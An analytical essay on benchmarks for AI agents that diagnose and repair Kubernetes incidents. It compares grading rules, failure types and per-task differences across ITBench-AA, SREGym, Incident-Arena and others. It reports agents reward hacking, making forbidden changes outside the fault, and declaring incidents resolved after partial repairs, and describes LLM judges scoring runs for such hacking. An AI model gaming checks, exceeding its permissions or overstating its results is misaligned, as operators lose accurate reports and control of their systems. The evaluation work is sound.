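An agent unsure of the cause of a failure can name several possible causes. *ITBench-AA* (2026) discourages this by penalizing each wrong one. IBM and Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, based it on ITBench, but it is a recorded benchmark and grades only diagnosis.

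The benchmark has 59 tasks, of which 40 are public and 19 are withheld so that developers can't train on them. In each task, the model uses shell commands to search a stored snapshot of a Kubernetes incident, for up to 100 turns, and submits a list of the components it identifies as the cause. All models use the same harness, Stirrup, and attempt each task three times.

If the list omits any true cause, the run scores zero. Otherwise, its score is its *precision*:

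precision = true causes named / all causes named

In one public task, a network policy blocks traffic to a shop's front end. An agent that names only that policy scores 1. If it also names the front end, it scores 1/2, and if it adds two wrong causes, it scores 1/3. In an incident with two causes, an agent that names one of them and nothing else scores zero.

A score on this benchmark can therefore differ from the share of incidents that the agent diagnosed. If every incident had a single cause, an agent that always named that cause plus one component that was not at fault would score 50%. If the rule only required the list to include the true causes, the same agent would score 100%.

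Penalizing guesses makes sense, since an engineer who receives five suspects still has most of the work to do. But the rule also penalizes an error that is partly a product of the test. Artificial Analysis and IBM note that models that investigate for too long tend to name the mechanism that injected the fault, such as the controller of a fault-injection tool. That controller did cause the trouble in the simulated system, but it is not on the answer list, so naming it counts as a mistake. A production system would normally have no such controller.

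At the launch on 27 May 2026, no model reached 50%:

| Model | Score | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47% | not given |
| GPT-5.5 | 46% | 31 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 42% | not given |
| Gemma 4 31B | 37% | 58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 30% | 83 |

Among the models with a stated turn count, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took the most turns and had the lowest score. Artificial Analysis and IBM attribute its low score to the penalty for extra causes. Gemma 4 31B scored seven points higher and cost $0.14 per task, compared with Gemini's $2.23.

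These results have been superseded by Artificial Analysis' current leaderboard, the undated *ITBench-AA Benchmark*. GPT-5.6 Sol is first with 56.2%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5%. GPT-6 Astra takes the fewest turns of any model listed (12.9 per task), but its score is not in the top three. The leading scores have risen about nine points since May. The combined score doesn't show how much of that gain comes from finding more causes and how much from naming fewer components that weren't at fault.

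### Correct answers without the evidence

An agent can also reach the right answer before it has gathered the evidence for it. *Cloud-OpsBench* measures this by listing the facts that an investigation of each case should uncover, three on average. The agent can usually establish each fact in several ways. A program checks the agent's recorded tool calls to see which facts it observed, so merely asserting a fact in the answer earns no credit.

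One case shows how this works. Kubernetes sends a service's traffic to pods whose labels match the service's selector. The shipping service's selector was looking for pods labeled "shipping_service", while the pods' label was "shippingservice", without the underscore. To complete the evidence, the agent has to see that the service has no pods behind it. It then has to read both the selector and the pods' labels, or a configuration file that contains the two together. In logical notation:

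no pods behind the service AND (configuration file OR (selector AND labels))

In one run, the agent saw that there were no pods, read the selector, and correctly reported a mismatch. The run gets full credit for its answer but fails on evidence because the agent never looked at the labels.

Requiring complete evidence changes the scores a great deal. These are results for three models on Online Boutique, with the same runs graded in three ways. The last column follows from subtracting the correct diagnoses that lacked evidence:

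| Model | Right component | Right component and fault type | Right on both, with complete evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 68% | 35% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 86% | 72% | 56% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61% | 42% | 33% |

GPT-5 ties with Qwen3.5-27B under the first rule but falls 21 points behind it under the last. Under the last rule, GPT-5 is also only two points ahead of Qwen3-14B, a small model that it beats by 26 points on correct answers. On Train Ticket, the evidence requirement lowers GPT-5's score from 68% to 39%. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so these results are weak evidence about current models, but they show how strongly a ranking can depend on the grading rule.

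Agents also make the opposite error, in which they collect all the required evidence but misread it and give a wrong diagnosis. Qwen3-14B did this in 21.7% of Online Boutique cases, compared with 3.9% for GPT-5, which more often stopped too early.

*Cloud-OpsBench* checked whether its evidence lists were so narrow that they marked sound investigations as incomplete. It reviewed 100 runs, from three models, that had a correct diagnosis but incomplete evidence. In 73, the agent stopped at an informative error message without tracing it to its source. In 22, the evidence was ambiguous and the agent in effect guessed. The agent established the cause by a valid route missing from the list in only five runs.

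Whether missing evidence matters depends on how the diagnosis will be used. An experienced engineer would probably accept the diagnosis of the shipping service, because a selector with no matching pods and an odd underscore leaves little doubt. In a Train Ticket case, however, a service was trying to reach its database on port 34001. The agent saw the refused connections and correctly diagnosed a wrong port, but it never looked up the correct one, 3306, which a repair would need. An agent that goes on to repair the system after such a diagnosis has to find the missing fact or guess it, so a correct diagnosis can still lead to a failed repair.

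### When judges disagree

Agents sometimes satisfy a grader without doing the task it was meant to measure, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Benchmark developers try to prevent this. Clark and colleagues, for example, keep the test machinery out of the agent's reach. Estimating how often reward hacking happens is harder, because someone has to judge what the agent was trying to do.

Incident-Arena's developers gave this job to four language models. Each read the records of the runs and gave every run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.3 or more marked a run as suspicious, a broad category that includes questionable behavior with no effect on the result. A score of 0.85 or more meant that the agent had apparently adopted a strategy to pass the checks in place of the intended repair. On the 2,272 runs that all four models scored, they reached very different totals:

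| Judge | Runs flagged at all | Runs in the serious category |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.3% | 3.2% |

As judges, Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra put a run in the same category only 44% of the time, with a kappa of 0.12, which is barely better than chance. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra chose the same category for only 51% of runs, but their rankings of the runs by suspicion had a correlation of 0.85. They mostly agreed on which runs looked worse but disagreed on how bad a run had to look to count as suspicious.

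Humans did not grade all these runs, so we can't tell which judge was closest. The set is also incomplete, mainly because some models refused to score some records. Opus 5.5 refused 696 of the 3,000, and those runs may differ from the rest. A single judge's reward hacking rate is therefore hard to interpret, though all four judges put the serious cases at a few percent or less.

SREGym's judges agreed much more often, on 88 to 97% of diagnoses, probably in large part because their task was different. They used nine specific questions to compare a short text with a known answer. Incident-Arena's judges had to infer an agent's intentions from a long record of its actions, with no reference answer for those intentions.

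## How success varies with the type of failure

Clark and colleagues summarize their main SREGym finding as "up to 40% differences in end-to-end results" between kinds of failure. This figure is in percentage points and compares the same agent's results on different groups of failures. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, for example, succeeded in 63.7% of its runs on one group and 17.9% on another, a gap of 46 points, or 72% of the higher rate. This is the largest gap in their results, so "up to 40%" is slightly too low.

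The groups come from the history of the benchmark. Clark and colleagues took 34 of the 90 problems from AIOpsLab and ITBench, and most of these involve a single fault in an application. Another 43 problems have similar faults but in different applications and components. The last 13 have faults or patterns of failure that the older benchmarks lack, such as bad disks, metastable failures and some combinations of faults. These are the end-to-end success rates in a quiet system:

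| Agent | Ported (34 problems) | Similar (43) | New (13) | Gap, ported to new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 58.9% | 17.9% | 46 points |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 60.8% | 70.5% | 28.2% | 33 points |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 61.2% | 15.4% | 42 points |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 32.6% | 10.3% | 17 points |

The three strongest agents scored within six points of each other on the ported problems, so success depended much more on the group of problems than on which of these agents was used. Kimi K2.5 has the smallest gap between groups only because it did badly in every group.

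Memorized answers probably explain little of the gap. The ported problems have been public since 2025, so models might have learned the answers in training. But if that explained the gap, scores should be lower on the 43 similar problems than on the ported ones, because the similar problems are new to the models but have familiar kinds of fault. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 scored five points lower on the similar problems, but Claude Code scored ten points higher and Codex three points higher.

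Most of the added difficulty of the new failures is in diagnosis. Claude Code repaired about the same share of new failures as ported ones (74% and 72%), but its diagnosis rate fell from 75% on ported failures to 38% on new ones. In its 39 runs on new failures, it made 29 working repairs, but only 11 followed a correct diagnosis. Codex also fell from 76% to 26% on diagnosis, and its repair rate fell from 67% to 41%. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 fell from 71% to 33% on diagnosis and from 83% to 59% on repair.

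### Metastable failures

SREGym's metastable failures each have two causes, and one of them produces no symptom of its own. One problem uses Hotel Reservation, a demonstration booking application, and develops as follows:

1. The test software gives the application a bad setting. Calls between services time out after only 50 milliseconds, and a caller may retry up to 30 times.
2. It sends 3,000 requests per second, which leaves the application little room to cope with anything else.
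3. A brief burst of processor load slows the services down, so calls take longer than 50 milliseconds and time out.
4. The callers all retry. If every request used all its retries, 3,000 calls per second would become more than 90,000.
5. The burst ends, but the retries now keep the services too busy to answer in time. More calls time out, which leads to more retries.

The second cause is a tight resource limit, which keeps the system from absorbing the extra work. Another metastable problem also combines a bad setting with a tight resource limit, but there the setting makes programs spend too much time clearing unused memory.

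The setting is fairly easy to find because its effects appear in traces. The limit causes no errors or failed traces, so an agent will find it only by reading the deployment's configuration. Even then, the limit may not look wrong, because programs normally run under resource limits, and the agent has to work out that this one is too tight for the load.

Clark and colleagues found that agents usually diagnosed only the bad setting, and that none identified both causes on any metastable problem. In one run, Codex found the limit but blamed it for the whole failure and dismissed the bad setting as a side effect.

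This also makes the repair harder, because correcting the setting doesn't end the failure while the system is still working through the overload. A restart clears the accumulated work, so agents could sometimes restore service without finding the limit.

Agents also did worse when they missed the setting behind the memory-clearing problem. That setting, GOGC, controls how often programs written in Go reclaim unused memory. When it is far too low, programs do this constantly. In one run, the agent saw a gap of about 300 milliseconds between the front end and a service called profile-service, although the service's own code finished in microseconds. It concluded that the delay must be in the network and diagnosed a traffic rule that added about 150 milliseconds in each direction.

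No such rule existed. The agent had never looked at GOGC, and it blamed one service for a problem that affected all of them. It proposed removing the rule and did not restart the programs, so the slowdown continued. The agent had some reason to suspect the network, since time lost outside a service's own code is often lost there. But it could have checked that the rule existed before submitting it as the cause.

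### A disk fault that looks like a software fault

The disk problem has only one cause, but it lies below the software that reports the error. SREGym causes some file reads on one machine to fail, as they would if part of its disk had gone bad. The MongoDB databases on that machine cannot read files they need and crash with the message "input/output error."

Stratus, Claude Code and Codex each attempted this problem three times in a quiet system. In some runs, the agent blamed memcached, a program that keeps frequently used data in memory, for dropping its connections to MongoDB. Other diagnoses were that users had overwhelmed memcached or that the application handled errors badly. None of these diagnoses included a possible hardware fault.

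No run earned points on more than two of the diagnosis checklist's nine questions, a score of 0.22. All nine runs scored zero on the three questions about mechanism. A vague diagnosis could have earned a point on one of those three, which required only that it not name an unrelated type of fault, but every run named one.

Clark and colleagues point out that no agent suggested the usual disk checks, such as reading the operating system's messages with dmesg or the disk's health records with smartctl. These checks might not have revealed the fault, because the benchmark only simulates a bad disk and the real disk's health records could look normal. A simpler check would have been to list the machine each pod runs on with kubectl and see whether the crashing databases were all on the same one. If they were, moving them to another machine would have been a sensible repair, whereas better error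 handling in the application would have left them on the bad disk.

The agents seem to have looked for the fault in the layer where they found the error message. That works for most application faults, and it worked for the wrong port, where the bad routing rule was one step away from the message about refused connections. But a disk error passes through the database and perhaps a cache before it reaches the application, and each program reports it in its own terms.

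### Several faults at once

SREGym can also inject two unrelated faults together. In one problem on Social Network, a scheduling mistake prevents Kubernetes from placing a monitoring program on any machine, and a wrong port breaks the service that handles user IDs. Users notice only the port fault, because they never use the monitoring program. The agent has to recognize that the port fault is more urgent.

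The less important fault is probably easier to see. Between 57 and 69% of the agents' read-only kubectl commands were "kubectl get", which lists parts of the system and their status. A list of pods would show at once that the monitoring program was not running, but the service with the wrong port would look healthy, as user-service did in the earlier example.

In a *correlated failure*, several components fail together because they depend on the same thing. The agent needs one explanation for many symptoms, whereas the two faults on Social Network need two explanations. A rule such as "look for a single common cause" would help with a correlated failure but mislead the agent on the Social Network faults. Clark and colleagues found that agents tended to draw partial conclusions about failures with more than one cause.

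### Stopping at the first plausible anomaly

Agents also failed on ordinary faults because they settled on a cause too early. In the online shop with the missing environment variable, neither Claude Code nor Stratus inspected the front end. Claude Code blamed the system that collects traces. A missing variable is no harder to understand than a wrong port, but the agents stopped searching once they found something else that looked wrong.

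In another problem, the test software sets an invalid password on Valkey, an in-memory database. A service that depends on Valkey can no longer log in and crashes. Agents often blamed a shortage of memory because the containers had low memory limits, even though they had seen a basic connection to the database succeed and only the application's own connection fail, which suggests a login problem. In one run, the agent mentioned the password command several times as a possible cause but still blamed memory.

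Agents blamed harmless memory limits here, yet overlooked the limits that mattered in the metastable failures. Telling an agent to check resource limits would therefore not be enough. The agent needs to test whether a limit explains the symptoms, for instance by comparing the limit with the memory the program actually uses.

A written diagnosis makes the error harder to correct. Clark and colleagues observed that once an agent had named a cause, it tended to read later evidence as support for that cause and did not come up with alternatives. They argue that a human engineer would pursue several explanations at once, but human engineers also fix on early theories, and the paper includes no human trial for comparison.

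Background disturbances give an agent more false leads. An agent could often rule one out by checking again after two minutes, because a disturbance passes while the real fault remains. Agents seldom waited to check. Deliberate waits made up 4.2% of Claude Code's tool calls without disturbances and only 2.8% with them.

The effect on end-to-end success differed by group:

| Agent, with disturbances | Ported | Similar | New | Gap, ported to new |
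|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 45.1% | 44.2% | 10.3% | 35 points |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 56.6% | 48.7% | 3 points |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 51.0% | 50.4% | 17.9% | 33 points |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 30.2% | 12.8% | 15 points |

For Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, the gap between the ported problems and the new failures shrank only because the ported problems became much harder. Its score fell 19 points on the ported problems and eight on the new failures, where it had started lower.

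More strangely, Claude Code's success rate on new failures rose from 28.2% (11 of 39 runs) to 48.7% (19 of 39), and its gap nearly disappeared. Correct diagnoses rose from 15 to 20, and more of the repairs followed a correct diagnosis, but the total number of repairs rose only from 29 to 30. If a disturbance sometimes cleared a metastable failure by accident, by restarting an overloaded program, that would mainly have increased the number of repairs, so it probably doesn't explain the improvement.

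Nothing in the agents' tool use clearly explains this. Chance may account for part of it, since the group has only 13 problems. No other agent gained more than three points on the new failures, so the result is too isolated to suggest that disturbances help. But it does mean that Claude Code's 33-point gap in a quiet system is not fixed.

### What counts as a type of failure

The new failures are a loose group rather than a single type. They differ from the ported problems in at least three ways: some faults lie in a lower layer of the system, some failures have several causes, and the agents have probably seen fewer examples of the new problems. Any of these differences could lower the success rate, and the group averages cannot separate their effects.

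A rough calculation suggests that the number of causes doesn't fully explain why agents diagnosed fewer of the new failures. Codex diagnosed 76.5% of the ported failures. If every new failure contained two such faults, and finding one had no effect on finding the other, Codex would diagnose 0.765 × 0.765 = 58.5% of them. It actually diagnosed 25.6%. The same calculation gives 56% for Claude Code and 50% for Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, compared with actual rates of 38% and 33%. All three therefore did worse than they would have if each of the 13 new failures had contained two ordinary faults. The hidden limits in metastable failures are presumably harder to find than an ordinary fault.

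The disk problem shows that an agent can fail completely even when a problem has only one cause. It might be hard because of the layer where the fault occurs, because it is unfamiliar, or both. Models' training data surely includes a great deal about bad disks, but it may include few examples of an engineer tracing a database crash to a bad disk.

SREGym's developers could separate some of these effects because its software lets them combine faults freely. They could test a wrong port alone, a disk error alone, and each of them with the same second fault added. Comparing the two single faults would show the effect of changing from a port to a disk, and comparing each single fault with its combined version would show the effect of a second cause. They could also give some agents a short guide to disk checks to test for unfamiliarity. If those agents then solved the disk problem, the difficulty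 was in knowing where to look.

*InfraBench* separates the layers more explicitly, with twelve incidents across hardware, local systems, distributed systems and user applications. They include a server whose power must be restored through its remote-management controller, and silent data corruption, in which stored data changes without any error message. Each layer has only three incidents on average, so one unusually hard incident could make a whole layer look difficult.

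Even a narrow failure type can contain very different problems. Both of the metastable failures described above combine a bad setting with a tight limit, but retries leave obvious signs in traces and constant memory clearing does not. Labels also mean different things in different benchmarks. A "network failure" could be a wrong port, which the agent can correct, or a fault-injection tool dropping packets. Clark and colleagues object that the only real repair in the second case is to stop the tool. Six of ITBench's scenarios use such a tool.

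Single faults in one application also vary in difficulty. In Qi and colleagues' results, success ranged from 0% on DNS faults to 100% on processor overloads. That range is wider than any gap between SREGym's groups, even if the answer format explains part of it. A benchmark that reported a single score for "application faults" would average these two fault types together.

### How the mix of incidents changes the score

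An overall score depends on how many problems of each type the benchmark contains. The 77 ported and similar problems can be treated as one group of familiar failures. If *w* is the share of new failures, then:

overall rate = (1 − *w*) × rate on familiar failures + *w* × rate on new failures

In a quiet system, Claude Code succeeded in 153 of its 231 runs on familiar failures (66.2%) and 11 of 39 on new ones (28.2%). New failures make up 13 of SREGym's 90 problems, so *w* is 0.144 and the overall rate is 60.7%. If they made up half of the incidents, the rate would be:

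0.5 × 66.2% + 0.5 × 28.2% = 47.2%

The agent would have lost more than 13 points without changing at all. The other two strong agents would lose slightly more:

| Share of new failures | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | Codex, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 61.0% | 59.7% |
| 14%, as in SREGym | 60.7% | 54.8% | 53.3% |
| 50% | 47.2% | 39.5% | 37.6% |
| 100% | 28.2% | 17.9% | 15.4% |

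The mix of problems can also change how agents rank. If SREGym contained only the 34 ported problems, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 would be first with 63.7%, three points ahead of Claude Code. Including the similar and new problems puts Claude Code ahead.

The share of new failures has a large effect on an agent's score only if the agent does much better or worse on them than on familiar ones. With background disturbances, Claude Code did almost as well on new failures as on familiar ones, so raising the share of new failures to half would lower its score by about two points, from 53.7% to 51.6%.

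SREGym's 14% share reflects how its developers built the benchmark, not how often such failures happen. A company that rents its machines from a cloud provider may rarely have to deal with a bad disk, while one that owns thousands of servers will see them regularly. Either company could use the mix of failures from its own incident records in the formula. The answer would still be approximate, because SREGym's largest application has about 40 services, while large internet companies often run thousands, which gives an agent many more places to look.

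Adding more problems would not necessarily make the mix more realistic. Clark and colleagues count 3,623 workable pairs of a fault and a component. Of these, 3,475 (96%) come from 25 faults that can affect any pod, and only nine involve the machines or their operating systems. A random sample of 90 pairs would usually include none of those nine, so a seemingly broad benchmark would leave out a kind of fault that agents find especially hard.

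An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. Datadog describes adding a feature to Bits Investigation, its agent for production incidents. The feature improved the type of investigation the company had been testing, but other investigations got worse, although nothing crashed and no test failed. If an agent gets 10 points better on half of its incidents and 10 points worse on the other half, its average stays the same.

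### Results from newer agents

The models in these experiments date from early 2026, and stronger ones have since replaced them. In October 2026, Datadog released Scout 1.0, which powers Bits Investigation. According to Sugue, Datadog says Scout was competitive with leading models on SREGym at its "high" setting, which uses more computation. Sugue's report gives no success rates or breakdown by type of failure, so it doesn't show whether Scout handles bad disks or metastable failures better than the earlier agents.

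Datadog trained Scout on simulated investigations it built from past incidents with known causes. This could help with unfamiliar failures if the company's records contain enough of them. If the records mostly contain bad settings and failed releases, the training could raise the overall score without narrowing the gap between those failures and unfamiliar ones.

An agent can get a high overall score on SREGym even if the gap has not closed. If it solved all 77 familiar problems and none of the 13 new ones, it would score 85.6%. Any higher score requires solving some of the new problems. To score 95%, an agent would have to solve at least 65% of them, even if it solved every familiar problem.

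Devin Oncall scored 100% on SREGym-Lite, so it had no gap between familiar and new failures on that test. How far this result applies to other new failures depends on how many the test includes. If it includes a fair number, the best agents have closed most of the gap that Clark and colleagues measured. If this reduced set consists mainly of familiar problems, the score is little evidence that the gap has narrowed, because even Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 solved two-thirds of familiar problems in a quiet system.

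## Why agents with similar averages fail on different tasks

Some tasks are hard for every agent, but others are hard for one agent and easy for another. Statisticians call this an *interaction* between agent and task, meaning that which agent is better, or by how much, depends on the task. When the interaction is strong, two agents can have the same average score but fail on mostly different tasks.

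Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026), in *Incident-Arena*, ran ten agents on 20 live incidents, and a run passed only if the service recovered and the repair was safe. GPT-6 Astra, in the Codex harness, and Claude Opus 5.5, in Claude Code, attempted each incident 15 times. These are their pass rates on four of the tasks, which serve as an illustration and are not a random sample:

| Task | Planted faults | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
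|---|---|---|---|
| sends-crawl-then-store-slows | 3 | 0% | 87% |
| sends-fail-strict-pool-16 | 2 | 0% | 47% |
| sends-fail-during-compliance-window | 1 | 87% | 20% |
| distractor-volume-shell | 1 | 93% | 27% |
| Average | | 45% | 45% |

Each agent passed 27 of its 60 runs on these tasks, yet on any one of them the choice of agent matters a great deal. Without an interaction, an agent's rate on a task would depend only on how good the agent is overall and how hard the task is. The interaction is what remains after subtracting both:

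interaction = agent's rate on the task − agent's average − task's average + overall average

Counting only these two agents and four tasks, that is 0 − 45 − 43 + 45 = −43 points for Astra on the first task and +43 for Opus 5.5.

Over all 20 tasks, Astra passed 59% of its runs and Opus 5.5 passed 54%. Each agent did better than the other on nine tasks, and they tied on two. The overall gap is five percentage points, but the average gap on a single task is 32. If the two agents were equally good at every task, chance alone would produce an average gap of roughly 11 points.

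Using whichever agent did better on each task would have raised the pass rate to 73%. That figure is optimistic because it depends on choosing the agent after seeing the results, so it includes some lucky passes.

These rates come from the paper's table of results by task and model, which agrees with the paper's totals. Some of the table's cells conflict with a chart in the same paper, which shows three runs per task at one reasoning setting for each model. Opus 5.5 failed all 15 runs on new-records-and-jobs-fail in the table but passed all three in the chart. Astra passed 13 of 15 runs on writes-and-queue-oom in the table but none of the three in the chart. The eight rates for the four tasks above are compatible with the chart.

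### What 15 runs and 20 tasks can show

Fifteen runs are enough to detect a very large difference on one task. An agent that fails all 15 could have a true success rate as high as 22%, and one that passes 13 could have a true rate anywhere from 60% to 98%. These ranges don't overlap, so Opus 5.5 really was better on sends-crawl-then-store-slows. But on desk-and-queue-oom, Astra passed nine runs and Opus 5.5 passed six, and that gap could easily be due to chance.

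Comparing the two agents on 20 tasks also makes it more likely that at least one large gap will arise by chance. Under a stricter threshold that corrects for this (Fisher's exact test at 0.05/20), five tasks still show a clear difference, with Astra ahead on four and Opus 5.5 on one. Two of Astra's four are the tasks with contradictory cells. Excluding them leaves Astra clearly ahead on two tasks and Opus 5.5 on one.

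The 15 runs consist of three at each of five reasoning settings, so they are not exact repeats. They also can't support a ranking of all ten agents on a single task. *CogArena* (2026), which scores agents on behavioral experiments, has at most ten sessions for each model and task. It concludes that single-task results don't support comparisons between models, because the intervals overlap on most tasks.

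A more serious objection is that the tasks overlap. Thirteen of the 20 use the same Slack-like messaging system, and four of those combine the same two faults, one in the channel service's pool of database connections and one in its control of channel membership. Astra passed 2 of its 60 runs on those four tasks, compared with 26 for Opus 5.5. Those failures may reflect a single weakness counted four times.

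Fu and colleagues say that the task builders tried to target gaps in the abilities of frontier models. A task built around one model's weakness tends to exaggerate the differences between models. The kind of fault, its timing and the application also vary together, so the results can't establish what makes a task suit one agent. For example, Astra did much better than Opus 5.5 on tasks involving the business software Frappe, but all of those tasks have two faults in the running system, so either the application or the faults could be responsible.

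The experiment is therefore good evidence that large interactions exist, but it cannot show how common they are in production or which agent will do better on a new incident.

The harness may be part of the explanation. Four agents ran in Codex and four in Claude Code. On sends-crawl-then-store-slows, the Claude Code agents passed 33 of 60 runs and the Codex agents only 4. On sends-fail-during-compliance-window, the Claude Code agents passed 20 and the Codex agents 54. But these differences could also come from the models, since no model ran in both harnesses, all four Codex models came from OpenAI, and three of the four in Claude Code came from Anthropic. The fourth, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, passed the compliance-window task in 12 of 15 runs, much like the Codex agents, so the harness is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

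### Similar patterns in coding and scientific tasks

*TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) tested seven agents on 199 changes to a compiler for numerical arrays. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 passed 129 tasks, and Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 117. Both passed 78 of the same tasks, close to the 76 expected if their successes were independent. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.05. At least one of the two passed 84% of the tasks, compared with 65% for Claude Code alone.

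Each agent attempted each task once, so some of this disagreement must be run-to-run variation. Results by category suggest a real difference as well. On 20 tasks about new formats for storing arrays, Opus 4.7 passed 95% and GPT-5.5 passed 55%, a gap that is hard to attribute to chance. However, the agents wrote the tests for their own new features, which complicates the comparison.

*ScienceIDE* (2026) compares fifteen agents on 85 tasks in scientific software. In a single attempt at each task, the agent using Anthropic's Fable solved 57. Together, the fifteen agents solved 72, including 11 that were each solved by only one agent. Some of the increase from 57 to 72 comes from having fifteen attempts at each task instead of one, and a company would need a way to recognize the correct answer to benefit from it.

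Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated the size of such interactions across nine benchmarks of coding, science, web and assistance tasks. They divided the variation in 29,923 results among the tasks, the models, the harnesses and the combinations of these. The interaction between model and task was larger than the overall difference between models, and the same was true of harnesses. They conclude that a developer should ideally choose a model and harness for each task, though this requires knowing in advance what the task demands.

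The result does not hold for every benchmark. When Hardy and colleagues analyzed the nine benchmarks separately, overall differences between models were larger than the interaction between model and task in five of them. The interaction accounts for 1 to 11% of the variation within a benchmark under their preferred method, but 40 to 57% under a method based on distances between results. The higher range probably includes a good deal of chance variation, because few agents repeated a task under identical conditions.

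### When a lead reverses on another system

A company usually chooses an agent for its own system, so it matters whether the top agent on a benchmark is also the best on each application in that benchmark. *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* (Hu, Liu and Fu, 2026) examined this question for root-cause analysis by testing 16 methods on 778 recorded incidents from 11 systems, some of which were the same application under different traffic. The methods were statistical programs that rank possible causes, not agents built on language models.

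In one comparison across four traffic scenarios, a method called RCD led another, BARO, by an average of 13.5 percentage points. RCD was ahead in three scenarios, but in the high-traffic one it diagnosed none of the 26 incidents while BARO diagnosed 15%, so a company with heavy traffic that relied on the average would have chosen the wrong method.

Hu and colleagues compared each lead's average size with its standard deviation across systems. Of 15 leads whose average was larger than their standard deviation, 14 held on every system. Of eight whose average was smaller, six reversed on at least one system.

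Much of this regularity is arithmetic, because each comparison covers only three or four systems. With three systems, a lead cannot reverse on any of them if its margin is more than 1.15 times its spread. With four, the limit is 1.5 times. Comparing the margin with the spread is useful for summarizing the systems tested, but it did not predict results on a new one. When Hu and colleagues left out one system and used the others to choose between closely ranked methods, they chose wrongly in 4 of 19 cases where the margin was larger than the spread and 4 of 17 where it was not.

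Astra's lead over Opus 5.5 on Incident-Arena also reverses on one application. Astra is ahead by 17 points on Frappe and 27 on the online shop Saleor, but two points behind on the messaging system. If each application counts equally, the average margin is 13.8 points and the spread across applications is 14.6. These figures are rough because Saleor has only one task. Hu and colleagues also caution that agent benchmarks may behave differently from the ones they studied.

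A flaw in the test can also make two methods appear to switch rank. In one benchmark, 50 input files contained a duplicated column heading, which made the CIRCA method return the columns in their original order instead of ranking them. The software reported no error, and CIRCA appeared to lose to a weaker method on one application. After Hu and colleagues removed the duplicates, CIRCA's accuracy on that application rose from 43% to 67%, and the reversal disappeared.

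Changing the input files had an even larger effect. On the Sock Shop application, CIRCA led RCD by 31.5 points with one of the benchmark's two sets of input files and trailed it by 9.6 points with the other. A surprising result on one task is therefore a reason to check how the test was run before concluding that the agent is especially weak at that task.

### How each agent fails

Agents with similar averages may also fail in different ways. Fu and colleagues assigned each failed run on Incident-Arena to one class, using the first rule in a fixed order that it met. These are the shares for six of the ten models, leaving out a small "other" class:

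| Model | Ran out of time | Forbidden change | Fault or damage remained | Repair did not last | Stopped too early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 9% | 14% | 18% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 13% | 20% | 8% | 24% | 32% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5% | 25% | 5% | 24% | 34% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 27% | 10% | 11% | 26% | 25% |
| Grok 4.7 | 7% | 31% | 7% | 33% | 22% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 36% | 19% | 4% | 25% | 14% |

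Astra's failures were more than twice as likely as Opus 5.5's to be counted as timeouts, and less than half as likely to be counted as forbidden changes. The order of the classification rules somewhat affects these figures, because a run that made a forbidden change and then timed out counts only as a timeout. But even among failures that did not time out, forbidden changes account for 13% of Astra's and 24% of Opus 5.5's.

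The shares are approximate because the classification includes more failures than the pass rates imply (157 instead of 138 for Opus 5.5). They also reflect the model and harness together. Fu and colleagues attribute Muse Spark 1.3's timeouts to its provider, so a faster service might improve the agent's score without any change to the model.

Of the 439 forbidden changes with a detailed record, 261 affected a different part of the system from the fault, and only 57 changed the right setting by too much. An agent that often makes forbidden changes needs tighter permissions, but these would do little for one that runs out of time.

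Agents also declared incidents resolved after repairing only part of them. On the twelve tasks with more than one fault, runs that included the whole reference repair passed 53% of the time. Of the 595 runs that included only part of it, 15 (2.5%) passed, but the agent declared the incident resolved in 549 (92%).

Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, looked for similar differences in 310 recorded runs on the earlier benchmark ITBench. The agent used Codex with one of three models, and the researchers labeled each run using a list of 14 failure patterns:

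- Failed runs with Gemini-3-Flash contained 2.6 patterns on average. The agent typically found the right signals but stopped before checking its conclusion against the evidence.
- With Kimi-K2, the average was 4.7. The agent often quit just before solving the problem or kept looping, and in 92% of failed runs it took actions that did not match its stated reasoning.
- With GPT-OSS-120B, the average was 5.3. The agent lost earlier parts of the conversation in 24% of runs, which never happened with Gemini-3-Flash.

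Sebin and colleagues recommend a different remedy for each model, such as an outside check before Gemini-3-Flash can finish and explicit stopping rules for Kimi-K2. These recommendations are plausible, but the three models differed greatly in ability, naming 75.5%, 28.6% and 12.4% of the true causes on average. A weaker model may make more kinds of mistakes, so the study does not show how equally good agents differ.

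Not every pattern causes failure. Kimi-K2 repeated steps in more than 90% of its successful runs, and rechecking a metric is often sensible during an incident. Sebin and colleagues list incorrect verification as both a fatal flaw and a recoverable one, so its importance is unclear.

### Knowing when to stop

On Incident-Arena, many agents failed after they had done the necessary work. They took their first correct action a median of 3.3 minutes into the hour and usually completed the rest soon afterward. The full reference repair was included in 55% of runs, but only 59% of those runs passed.

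This loss varied by agent. Opus 5.5 made the full set of changes slightly more often than Astra (74% of runs against 70%), but Astra passed more runs. Grok 4.7 made all the changes in 63% of its runs but passed only 26%.

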